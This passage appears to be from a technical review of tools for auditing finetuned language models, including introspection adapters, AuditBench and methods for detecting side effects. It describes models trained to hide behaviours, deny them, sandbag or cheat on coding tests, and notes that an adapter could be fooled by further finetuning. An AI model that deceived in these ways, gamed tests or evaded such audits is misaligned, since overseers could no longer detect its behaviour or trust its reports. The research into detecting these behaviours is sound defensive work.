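where P is the probability that the model with the adapter currently gives to a description, P₀ is the probability before this stage, β is a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. With β = 1, doubling the probability of the good description and halving that of the bad one makes the expression in square brackets ln 4, and the loss falls to 0.22. Unlike the first stage, this one directly lowers the probability of a specific wrong answer.

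The second stage increased the share of correct descriptions, both for the kinds of behaviour used in training and for others. Shenoy and colleagues think it did this by suppressing invented reports. That is plausible, but these tests used models that had a behaviour to report, so they don't show how often the adapter invents one for a model that has none.

#### Effects of size and variety

Model size had the largest effect on accuracy. Shenoy and colleagues trained adapters for Qwen3 models of different sizes, using only the first stage of training, and tested them on new behaviours from the training categories. The share of correct descriptions rose from 37.7% for the model with 0.6 billion weights to 77.3% for the one with 14 billion. Without an adapter, the share stayed below 10% at every size, so the rise was not simply due to larger models being more willing to answer.

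The standard for "correct" is fairly loose here. Under the grader's instructions, "I have issues with response length" counts as a match for a model that gives very long answers. From that description, an auditor would know to check response length, but not whether the answers were too long or too short.

More varied training also helped, though mostly with familiar kinds of behaviour. Training on seven categories of behaviour instead of one raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy on new behaviours in those categories from 20.5% to 64.4%. Accuracy on AuditBench, a separate set of models with hidden behaviours, rose from 1.9% with one category to 10.0% with five, and did not improve with more.

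#### Harder cases

Shenoy and colleagues also tried their adapters on models unlike any in the training set. Nine of these had learned to answer harmful requests written in a cipher, while behaving normally on ordinary text. A program collected many of the adapted model's answers, grouped them and produced five guesses about the model's behaviour. One of the five guesses was correct in 57.8% of runs, and the program guessed correctly at least once for seven of the nine models.

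They then questioned the open copy of the model from Anthropic's auditing game, which exploits the supposed preferences of reward models, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes. Across 100 questions, the model reported 16 of its 52 behaviours with the adapter and two without it. But its answers never mentioned trying to get high scores from reward models, which is the aim behind all 52. The adapter was trained on models that each had only one behaviour to report, so it presumably had no practice in naming a common cause.

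The evidence is weaker for two models from a British government auditing exercise on sandbagging, deliberately performing badly to hide an ability. Human teams and ten detection methods had failed to identify these models reliably. With an adapter, 33.0% of their answers claimed some kind of sandbagging, compared with 15.8% for similar models that don't sandbag.

To see how little a single answer proves, suppose that one in ten of the models an auditor examines is sandbagging. If a randomly chosen answer claims sandbagging, the probability that the model really does it rises from 10% to only about 19%:

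(0.1 × 0.330) / (0.1 × 0.330 + 0.9 × 0.158) ≈ 0.19

Asking many questions would measure a model's rate precisely, but this helps only if models that don't sandbag all have rates near 15.8%. Shenoy and colleagues had few such models to compare and no harmless ones based on Llama 70B. They also warn that the adapter may have responded to another feature that the two models shared with the sandbagging models in its training set.

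### Learning from measured side effects

In all these experiments, the researchers chose a behaviour, trained it into a model and used it as the correct answer. This doesn't work for side effects, because nobody chose them. A label based on the customer-support company's dataset would be "answers questions about deliveries and refunds", and training an adapter on such labels would not teach it to mention weaker refusals.

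Yoshida and colleagues therefore took their labels from the side effects they had measured in 213 public finetunes, 121 of Qwen3-14B and 92 of Gemma3-12B-it. For each of 13 categories of harmful requests, including fraud, cyberattacks and copyright infringement, they labeled each finetune by the change in its average score for harmful compliance. A rise of at least 0.08 points counts as slightly riskier, and a rise of at least 0.60 as substantially riskier. Falls of at least the same sizes count as slightly or substantially safer. In the earlier example, the support company's score for cybercrime rose by 0.7, so the correct answer would be "substantially riskier".

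Some of these labels rest on very little evidence. The political persuasion category has only 20 prompts, so two answers that each score one point higher are enough for a model to be labeled "slightly riskier". A change that small could easily be due to chance in the grading. For violence, which has 327 prompts, the scores would have to rise by 27 points in total for the same label.

#### A separate input for the finetuning change

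Yoshida and colleagues also changed the adapter. At each layer, an ordinary introspection adapter calculates its contribution from the layer's input x, and the layer adds everything together:

h = W_base x + Δh + BAx

where Δh = ΔWx is what the finetuning adds to the output, and B and A belong to the introspection adapter. If W_base x is (2, 1) and Δh is (0.1, −0.1), the two add up to (2.1, 0.9). Later layers receive only the total, so they can't tell how much of it came from finetuning.

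The Delta-Aware Introspection Adapter (DAIA) receives the two parts separately:

h = W_base x + B[A₁ LN(W_base x) ; A₂ LN(Δh)]

The semicolon means the program joins the two lists of numbers end to end. LN is layer normalisation, which shifts and rescales a vector so that its entries have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then applies a learned scale. Normalisation turns the small change (0.1, −0.1) into (1, −1), which is as large as the normalised base output. But (0.2, −0.2) also becomes (1, −1), so the adapter has to estimate the size of the change from other information.

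This design requires the finetuning change to be separate from the base weights. All 213 finetunes meet this requirement because their developers published them as adapters. With a merged model, someone would first have to subtract the base weights to isolate the change.

#### Results on new finetunes

Yoshida and colleagues trained the adapters on nine of the categories and most of the finetunes. They put all finetunes from the same Hugging Face account in either the training set or the test set, so that near-copies of a training model wouldn't appear in the test. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each method correctly classified a new finetune as having become safer, riskier or neither. The probe is a small classifier trained to predict the answer from the finetuned model's activations on the same question.

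| Method | Qwen, trained categories | Qwen, new categories | Gemma, trained categories | Gemma, new categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common answer | 64.6 | 48.4 | 53.7 | 51.0 |
| Finetuned model alone | 12.9 | 22.3 | 29.4 | 31.8 |
| Probe | 66.4 | 45.0 | 50.9 | 47.1 |
| Ordinary introspection adapter | 71.6 | 47.0 | 52.7 | 43.6 |
| DAIA | 72.6 | 56.3 | 60.6 | 51.9 |

DAIA has the highest accuracy in every column, but for new categories on Gemma it beats always giving the most common answer by less than one percentage point. Its macro-F1, which gives rare and common answers equal weight, is lower there than the ordinary adapter's (26.3% versus 36.7%), which suggests that DAIA relies heavily on the common answer. DAIA does better on Qwen, where its macro-F1 on new categories is the highest of all the methods. The test included only 12 new finetunes of Qwen and nine of Gemma,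 so a few unusual models could change the ranking.

The finetuned models did badly without an adapter partly because the scoring program accepted only answers that contained exactly one of five fixed phrases. The large gap between their scores with and without an adapter is therefore less meaningful than the smaller gaps between the trained methods.

Yoshida and colleagues also trained adapters to write reports of 200 to 300 words on how a model's behaviour had changed. A language model read the answers of the base and finetuned models, wrote ten reference reports, and scored the adapters' reports against them. DAIA's reports scored higher overall than those from the ordinary adapter, and both did much better than the finetuned model alone. A probe can't write such a report, so this is the more useful ability. But Yoshida and colleagues didn't compare the adapters' reports with one standard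 report used for every model. Many finetuned models probably change in similar ways, so a standard report could have scored quite well.

### Whether adapters read weights or activations

The weight changes from finetuning affect an introspection adapter's answer only when the model multiplies them by an activation, since the adapter never receives them as a list of numbers. It can therefore report a change only if something in the question, or in the adapter's own effect on the activations, causes that change to affect the model's computation. Goel and colleagues leave open whether their adapter has learned to interpret weight changes or activations.

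Shenoy and colleagues found evidence that the information needed for a correct description is often already present in the activations. On Qwen3-14B, adding one fixed vector to the activations at a single layer more than doubled the share of correct descriptions. A rank-1 adapter at a single layer did 69% as well as a rank-16 adapter at every layer. Such small additions can't do much interpreting, so the model presumably does most of it.

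They also looked inside a model that had learned to add safety warnings about protective gear. When they asked it about its behaviour without the adapter, words related to the warnings scored highly in its middle layers but faded before the output. The adapter kept those words prominent up to the last layer. This is one example, and the model's behaviour had no secret trigger. The adapter may have to do more to reveal the topic when there is a trigger, as in Goel and colleagues' backdoors.

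Yoshida and colleagues' probe suggests that activations alone contain much of the information needed to classify changes in safety. On average, it did better than DAIA when the finetunes were familiar and only the categories were new. They describe this as consistent with earlier findings in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), and conclude that classification results don't show a clear practical advantage for introspection.

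Another experiment used pairs of finetunes, one safer and one riskier, and had both begin an answer with "I became slightly". Replacing one model's activations with the other's had the greatest effect in the feedforward blocks of the late layers, mainly in the part of the output computed with the base weights. Much of the judgment therefore seems to come from the base model's weights, acting on activations that finetuning altered earlier. The finetuning's direct contribution, Δh, mattered more in DAIA than in the ordinary adapter, which is what DAIA was designed to achieve.

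It is debatable whether any of this is introspection. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that leading models have privileged access to their own behaviour, meaning they know things about it that an outside observer would have to infer, but that this ability doesn't readily transfer between models or tasks. Shenoy and colleagues don't claim that their adapters give a model introspection in this strict sense. With DAIA, it is doubtful that the model is even describing itself. The model that writes the report isn't quite the finetuned model, because the finetuning change no longer enters the layer's output directly but only as data for the adapter.

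An adapter can also lead a model to describe behaviour it had before finetuning. Shenoy and colleagues trained an adapter on a base model that already had a hidden behaviour, such as giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback, and did not train the adapter to mention it. The base model with this adapter still described its behaviour in 8–10% of answers. An auditor could therefore mistake something the base model already did for an effect of finetuning.

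### Invented answers

Introspection adapters learn to produce text that matches a label, and the text doesn't show whether an answer is based on the weight diff or on what the training labels usually said. Both kinds of answer can sound equally confident. One of Goel and colleagues' models had learned about a successful campaign to remove armed officers from schools. The adapter's output described a successful campaign to remove school uniforms. Someone who saw only that output would have no reason to doubt the detail about uniforms more than the successful campaign.

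The adapter's mistakes often resemble its training data. For the sandbagging models, it typically said that the model would answer certain questions wrongly unless the user gave a password, which was true of the sandbagging models in its training set but not of the ones being tested. In one successful audit of a cipher model, the first guess on the list was that the model downplays medical emergencies, a behaviour the adapter often invented. The correct guess, that the model complies with requests uncritically, was second. When Shenoy and colleagues applied an adapter to the original base model, many of the behaviours it reported were also false and came from its training set.

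The choice of training examples affects both how often an adapter reports harm that isn't there and how often it misses real harm. Adding harmless characters to the training set lowered the share of correct descriptions of misaligned AuditBench models from an average of 40.5% to 25.6%. Shenoy and colleagues suspect that training on so many harmless models made the adapter less likely to report harm. An auditor can't tell from an adapter's answers alone whether it over-reports or under-reports harm.

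A reassuring answer is even weaker evidence. Shenoy and colleagues' adapters could describe behaviours that models had learned to deny, but nobody had trained those models to make the adapters give false answers. A publisher with something to hide could download a public adapter and keep finetuning the model until the adapter's answers sounded harmless.

Asking about one specific behaviour may reduce the problem. When Shenoy and colleagues included yes-or-no questions in training, the adapter was right more than 90% of the time about whether a model had a given behaviour. But the auditor has to think of the behaviour first, and a yes answer could still be wrong.

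The best check is to look for the reported behaviour in the finetuned model without the adapter. If the support company's model reported that it had become riskier on fraud, the company could send the original and finetuned models a few hundred requests for help with scams and compare the refusals. A reported hidden topic, such as the NBA, is harder to confirm because ordinary conversations won't reveal it and the adapter can't supply the code that would.

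## How descriptions of a finetune are tested

To grade a description of a finetune, a researcher needs to know what the finetuning changed, and nobody knows this completely for an ordinary finetune. The finetuning dataset doesn't list the side effects, and behavioural tests only cover changes that someone thought to test for. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* notes that human experts could check the claimed differences, but this doesn't scale.

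Checking the statements in a description also doesn't show what the description leaves out. A report could correctly state that the customer-support model apologises more often but omit its weaker refusals, which the company needs to know about.

Even true statements are hard to score. One common measure is how much more often a statement fits the finetuned model's answers than the base model's. In 100 pairs of answers, for example, "mentions tidal pools" might fit ten answers from the finetuned model and none from the base model, while "is the more formal answer" might fit the finetuned model's answer 55 times and the base model's 45 times. Both statements score 10 percentage points, but the first identifies the finetuned model every time it applies, and the second does so only 55% of the time. The paper therefore judges separately whether a statement predicts behaviour on new prompts, whether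 it is surprising, and whether it is neither too narrow nor too broad to be useful.

Most researchers have no known correct description of a finetune to grade against, so they train models to have a chosen behaviour (model organisms) and grade descriptions against that behaviour. This method assumes that the model learned the intended behaviour and that nothing else it learned matters.

### AuditBench

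*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) introduces 56 model organisms for comparing auditing tools. All are versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct that play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, and each has one of 14 hidden behaviours. For example, one gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions.

There are four models for each behaviour. Two learned it from 3,000 conversations that demonstrate it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other two learned it from 40,000 synthetic documents about fictional evaluations in which PRISM-4 showed the behaviour.

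After this training, many of the models readily admitted their behaviour when asked. To make the test harder, Sheshadri and colleagues used an automated program to get the models to confess, edited the confessions out of the answers, and trained the models on the edited answers. For half of the models they used a method called KTO, which also trains against the original confessions and made the models less likely to confess.

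The auditor is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It knows that PRISM-4 has a planted behaviour, and it can chat with the model and, in most setups, use one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it narrows its findings down to at most ten guesses. A second language model then decides whether any of them captures the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits of each model with each tool, or 896 audits per tool. The table shows some of the results:

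| Access to the model | Audits with a correct guess |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and text completion, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Chat and user-message sampling, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Chat and prefilling, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Chat and any one of these three, without generated prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
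| Chat with steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Text completion has the model continue raw text without chat markers. User-message sampling has it write the user's next message, and prefilling forces its answer to begin with certain words. These techniques were useful only when a helper model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time.

Tools that read or change activations were less successful. They raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, but lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points for the models trained with KTO.

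None of AuditBench's 13 setups compared PRISM-4 with its base model. The benchmark therefore tests how well an agent can describe a finished model, and its ranking doesn't show how useful ADL, Diff Mining or crosscoders would be to an auditor who has both models.

#### The result for introspection adapters

Shenoy and colleagues gave the same agent an introspection adapter, and the agent found the behaviour in 59% of audits. They report 53% for the next-best method and 44% for the best earlier method that uses activations. Without the agent, the adapter gave a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 models.

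The six-point lead may no longer exist. Sheshadri and colleagues later found an error in their training data, retrained the affected models and repeated their experiments. Their best tool now reaches 58.0%. Shenoy and colleagues presumably used the older models, since their figures for the other tools don't match the current ones. It is unclear how the adapter would do on the retrained models.

#### How the training method affects the scores

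The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for models that learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, and 22.2% for models that learned from conversations and had the KTO training. On the second group, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Text completion with generated prompts worked much better on models that learned from documents than on models that learned from conversations. It found the behaviour in 86.6% and 82.6% of audits in the two groups that learned from documents. Its overall rate was 58.0%, so it must have averaged only about 31% on the models that learned from conversations. This is probably because text completion asks a model to continue a document, which suits models that learned their behaviour from documents. A tool can therefore rank first partly because it suits the way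 researchers made the model organisms. All 56 models also come from narrow finetuning, which tends to leave clearer traces than ordinary finetuning.

### Why a good tool may not help the agent

Some tools found good evidence of the hidden behaviour without improving the agent's guesses. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give several reasons for it.

One problem is that the agent often doesn't use the tool. In two thirds of the audits that offered the simple version of text completion, the agent never called it. With prefilling, it often made the model begin with words the model would probably have used anyway. The generated prompts helped because the agent didn't have to come up with useful inputs itself.

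Misleading results can also distract the agent from better ideas. Petri's standard scenarios mostly concern sabotage and similar high-stakes situations. Agents that read its summaries sent the model about a third as many prompts as agents with chat alone, and half of these agents used their prompts to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. Steering towards honesty often made models falsely claim to be misaligned, and agents then investigated these claims.

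In other cases, the agents had the right evidence but didn't draw the right conclusion. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that passes only the given tests. A sparse autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is a strong hint, but the agents responded with general questions about puzzles and code. Recognising that a clue fits a known behaviour is much easier than working out the behaviour from the clue, so a tool can look excellent to researchers who already know the answer.

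The same kind of tool did help with one of the models that are sceptical of AI regulation only when discussing specific legislation. The agent identified this behaviour in one of 16 audits with chat alone, and in eight with the autoencoder, which found features for regulation and criticism of government.

### Mistakes in the answer key

Finetuning can teach a model something nobody intended. Sheshadri and colleagues had a language model search 11,060 audit transcripts for behaviours they hadn't planted. In 20.3% of the transcripts, PRISM-4 continued past the end of its answer and wrote the user's reply too. The cause was an error in the KTO data: an average of 11.2% of the training pairs had a user's message in place of the model's answer. Sheshadri and colleagues had the whole dataset, but they traced the error only after seeing its effect. Correcting it reduced the share of such answers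 in the worst-affected model from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the remaining cases were false alarms.

An agent that reported this behaviour would have correctly described an effect of the finetuning but received no credit. The same goes for behaviours that Llama had before finetuning.

A finetuned model may also lack the intended behaviour. AuditBench includes another set of models based on Qwen3-14B. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) screened 13 of them against preregistered criteria and found that only seven clearly showed their documented behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the Qwen models do have the planted behaviours, but they measured this with scenarios designed to bring those behaviours out, so the two results may reflect different standards. An auditor who fails to find a very weak behaviour has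 not necessarily done a bad job.

### How scores can mislead

Language models do most of the grading, so a score depends on the instructions they are given. Shenoy and colleagues' grader accepts a general fixation on animal welfare as a correct description of a model that withholds information when users might harm animals. An auditor given that description would probably look for unprompted remarks about animals and could easily miss the withheld information. AuditBench's grader has stricter instructions, under which vague or general observations are not enough. The adapter's 59% and its success on 50 of 56 models were therefore measured by different standards as well as different procedures.

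Allowing ten guesses also raises the score. Someone could submit the same list for every model without examining any of them. If the list included flattery, self-promotion, encouraging emotional attachment and agreeing with users who are wrong, those guesses alone would cover four of the 14 behaviours, for a success rate of 28.6%. The agent with chat alone reached 35.5%. An auditor also has to deal with the wrong guesses. If every audit produced ten different guesses and at most one was right, a success rate of 58% would mean that about 94% of all guesses were wrong.

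#### False positives

AuditBench cannot measure how often an agent would wrongly flag a harmless model, because every model in it has a planted behaviour and the agent knows this. Egler and colleagues' auditor had a more realistic task because it also had to judge benign finetunes. The 59% also does not account for false positives, such as the behaviours that Shenoy and colleagues' adapter wrongly reported for the unmodified base model.

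Kassem and colleagues report "false positive" rates of 40% to 60% for rival methods on their ten model organisms, but they count a false positive when a method fails to find any feature that changes the behaviour as expected. Most readers would call this a miss. The rates don't measure how often these methods find differences between models that behave the same.

A feature that really appears in only one model can still lead to a false conclusion. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of a feature for confessing past faults that researchers find in a finetuned model but not in the original. This difference doesn't prove that the finetuned model uses the feature, or that nobody could steer the original into confessing. The survey recommends treating such features as hypotheses until someone tests them.

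#### Descriptions that need no access to the model

A description can be correct even if the method that produced it learned nothing from the model. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested this with verbalisers that answer questions about another model's activations. In one standard test, the other model reads a text about, for example, the United States, and the verbaliser has to name the country's currency from the activations. Across six such tasks, a verbaliser trained for this purpose was right 64% of the time on average, and so was an ordinary copy of the same Llama model that saw only the text. With another model, Ministral, the ordinary copy was right 68% of the time and the trained verbaliser 61%.

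Li and colleagues then finetuned Llama on biographies of invented people, so that it knew facts the verbaliser didn't. When the people's details matched what their names suggested, the verbaliser named the right country in 72% of cases. After the researchers shuffled the details, it was right in only 3%. It got every answer wrong when both the names and the details were made up, although the finetuned model had learned those details. Most of its earlier correct answers must therefore have been guesses based on the names.

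These verbalisers described the activations of one model, not the differences between two, so the result doesn't directly apply to model diffing. Goel and colleagues' tests with hidden topics largely avoid the problem because the question gives no clue to the topic. Tests on published finetunes are more vulnerable, because a language model told only that a company finetuned a chat model for customer support could write a plausible report about politeness, refunds and slightly weaker refusals.

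### Tests on released models

Few tests use models that researchers didn't make for testing. Two examples are Zhong and Raghunathan's audit of three chat models and Yoshida and colleagues' work on public finetunes.

Kane and colleagues tested a different approach, which could help an auditor check a reported behaviour without knowing its trigger. They finetune a model on obvious examples of the suspected behaviour but train only a small, random share of the available weights. They expect a model that already has the behaviour in some situations to pick it up more easily than one that doesn't. To compare behaviours that are harder or easier to learn, they calculate

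R = (score after training a share of the weights) / (score after training all of them)

If the model scores 32 out of 100 for the behaviour after training 5% of the weights, and 50 after training all of them, R is 0.64.

The first test used five pairs of small models. In each pair, one model misbehaved, for example by leaving out obvious safety warnings, but only when the system prompt suggested that nobody would review its answers. Ten kinds of prompts designed to expose the behaviour couldn't distinguish these models from their harmless counterparts. Training 5% of the weights on examples without this trigger made the misbehaving model show the behaviour more strongly than its counterpart in all five pairs.

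The more interesting test used the released model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Other researchers had run a large automated search and found prompts that make it claim to have run code when it has no means of doing so. The search found no prompts that make it lash out angrily or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the adapter's weights trained, R was 0.64 for the invented code runs and 0.00 for the other two behaviours. Gemma3-27b-it, which tends to express apparent distress after several turns of conversation, also learned distressed answers more easily than two other models did. (The paper says in one place that Gemma needed 15–25% of the adapter's weights for this and in another that 5% was enough.)

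These results are encouraging, but it is less certain which behaviours these models really have than it is with model organisms. A search can miss prompts that elicit a behaviour. Some behaviours may also be harder to learn from a small share of the weights. In the tests on small models, even the model trained to leave tasks unfinished had trouble relearning to do so. Kane and colleagues didn't compare the released models with their base models, so a high R doesn't show that finetuning caused the behaviour. The auditor also has to suspect the behaviour first, perhaps because an introspection adapter reported it.

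### How developers check their models

Kane and colleagues cite Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind on auditing models before release, and write that these audits typically consist of prompting a model and looking at its responses. Such an audit can miss a change that the prompts don't bring out, such as the dishonesty in Claude Opus 4.7 that Anthropic discovered only after release.

Sheshadri and colleagues used model diffing on their own finetunes on a small scale. After correcting the KTO data, they compared three of the retrained models with the base model, using one method that compares answers and another that compares activations. They found no sign with either method that the models still wrote users' replies. But the comparison showed that the models sometimes invented facts, such as the number of weights in PRISM-4, and occasionally went off topic. The retrained models kept on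 average 95.4% of the base model's performance on four instruction-following tests, a figure that wouldn't have revealed these problems. A company that finetunes a public model could run the same comparison, since it has both models.

### A stronger test

A more realistic test would start with a broad training mixture, such as general chat, mathematics and customer-support conversations, and plant several behaviours in small parts of it. Researchers would then measure side effects on a large set of prompts and add these effects to the list of correct answers. The auditor wouldn't know how many behaviours there are, or whether a model has any.

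The test would also need an unmodified copy of the base model and a model finetuned on the same mixture without the planted behaviours. These controls would show whether a method reports harmful changes that aren't there. Another language model could write a report knowing only the purpose of the finetune, to show how much can be guessed.

Researchers could check each statement with the procedure from *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026). A language model proposes differences between the two models based on one set of answers, and a blinded test then checks whether each difference also appears in answers to other prompts. This matters because a method that makes many statements will get some right by chance. If two models behave identically and someone tests 100 statements at the usual 5% level, about five will seem true.

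To limit such errors, the procedure uses the Benjamini–Hochberg method. It sorts the p-values of m statements from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which

pₖ ≤ 0.05 × k/m

and accepts the first k statements. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there is no real difference.) For example, five statements with p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.028, 0.20 and 0.60 have limits of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first three pass. Under standard assumptions, on average at most 5% of the statements accepted this way are false.

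The final score should count both wrong statements and omissions. Suppose the customer-support model has eight known changes, and a report makes six statements, four of which each correctly describe a different change. Then 67% of the statements are correct, but the report covers only 50% of the known changes. Under AuditBench's rule, a report with a single correct statement would score just as well. The score should also give more weight to serious changes, because a report that finds four changes in style but misses the weaker refusals is not much use to the company.

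Backdoors would have to be handled separately, because a correct report of one would fail the blinded test if none of the new prompts contained the trigger. Researchers who planted the backdoor can add the trigger to the prompts. For a published model with an unknown trigger, other researchers could try Kane and colleagues' method, but nobody has yet shown that it works reliably in a realistic audit.
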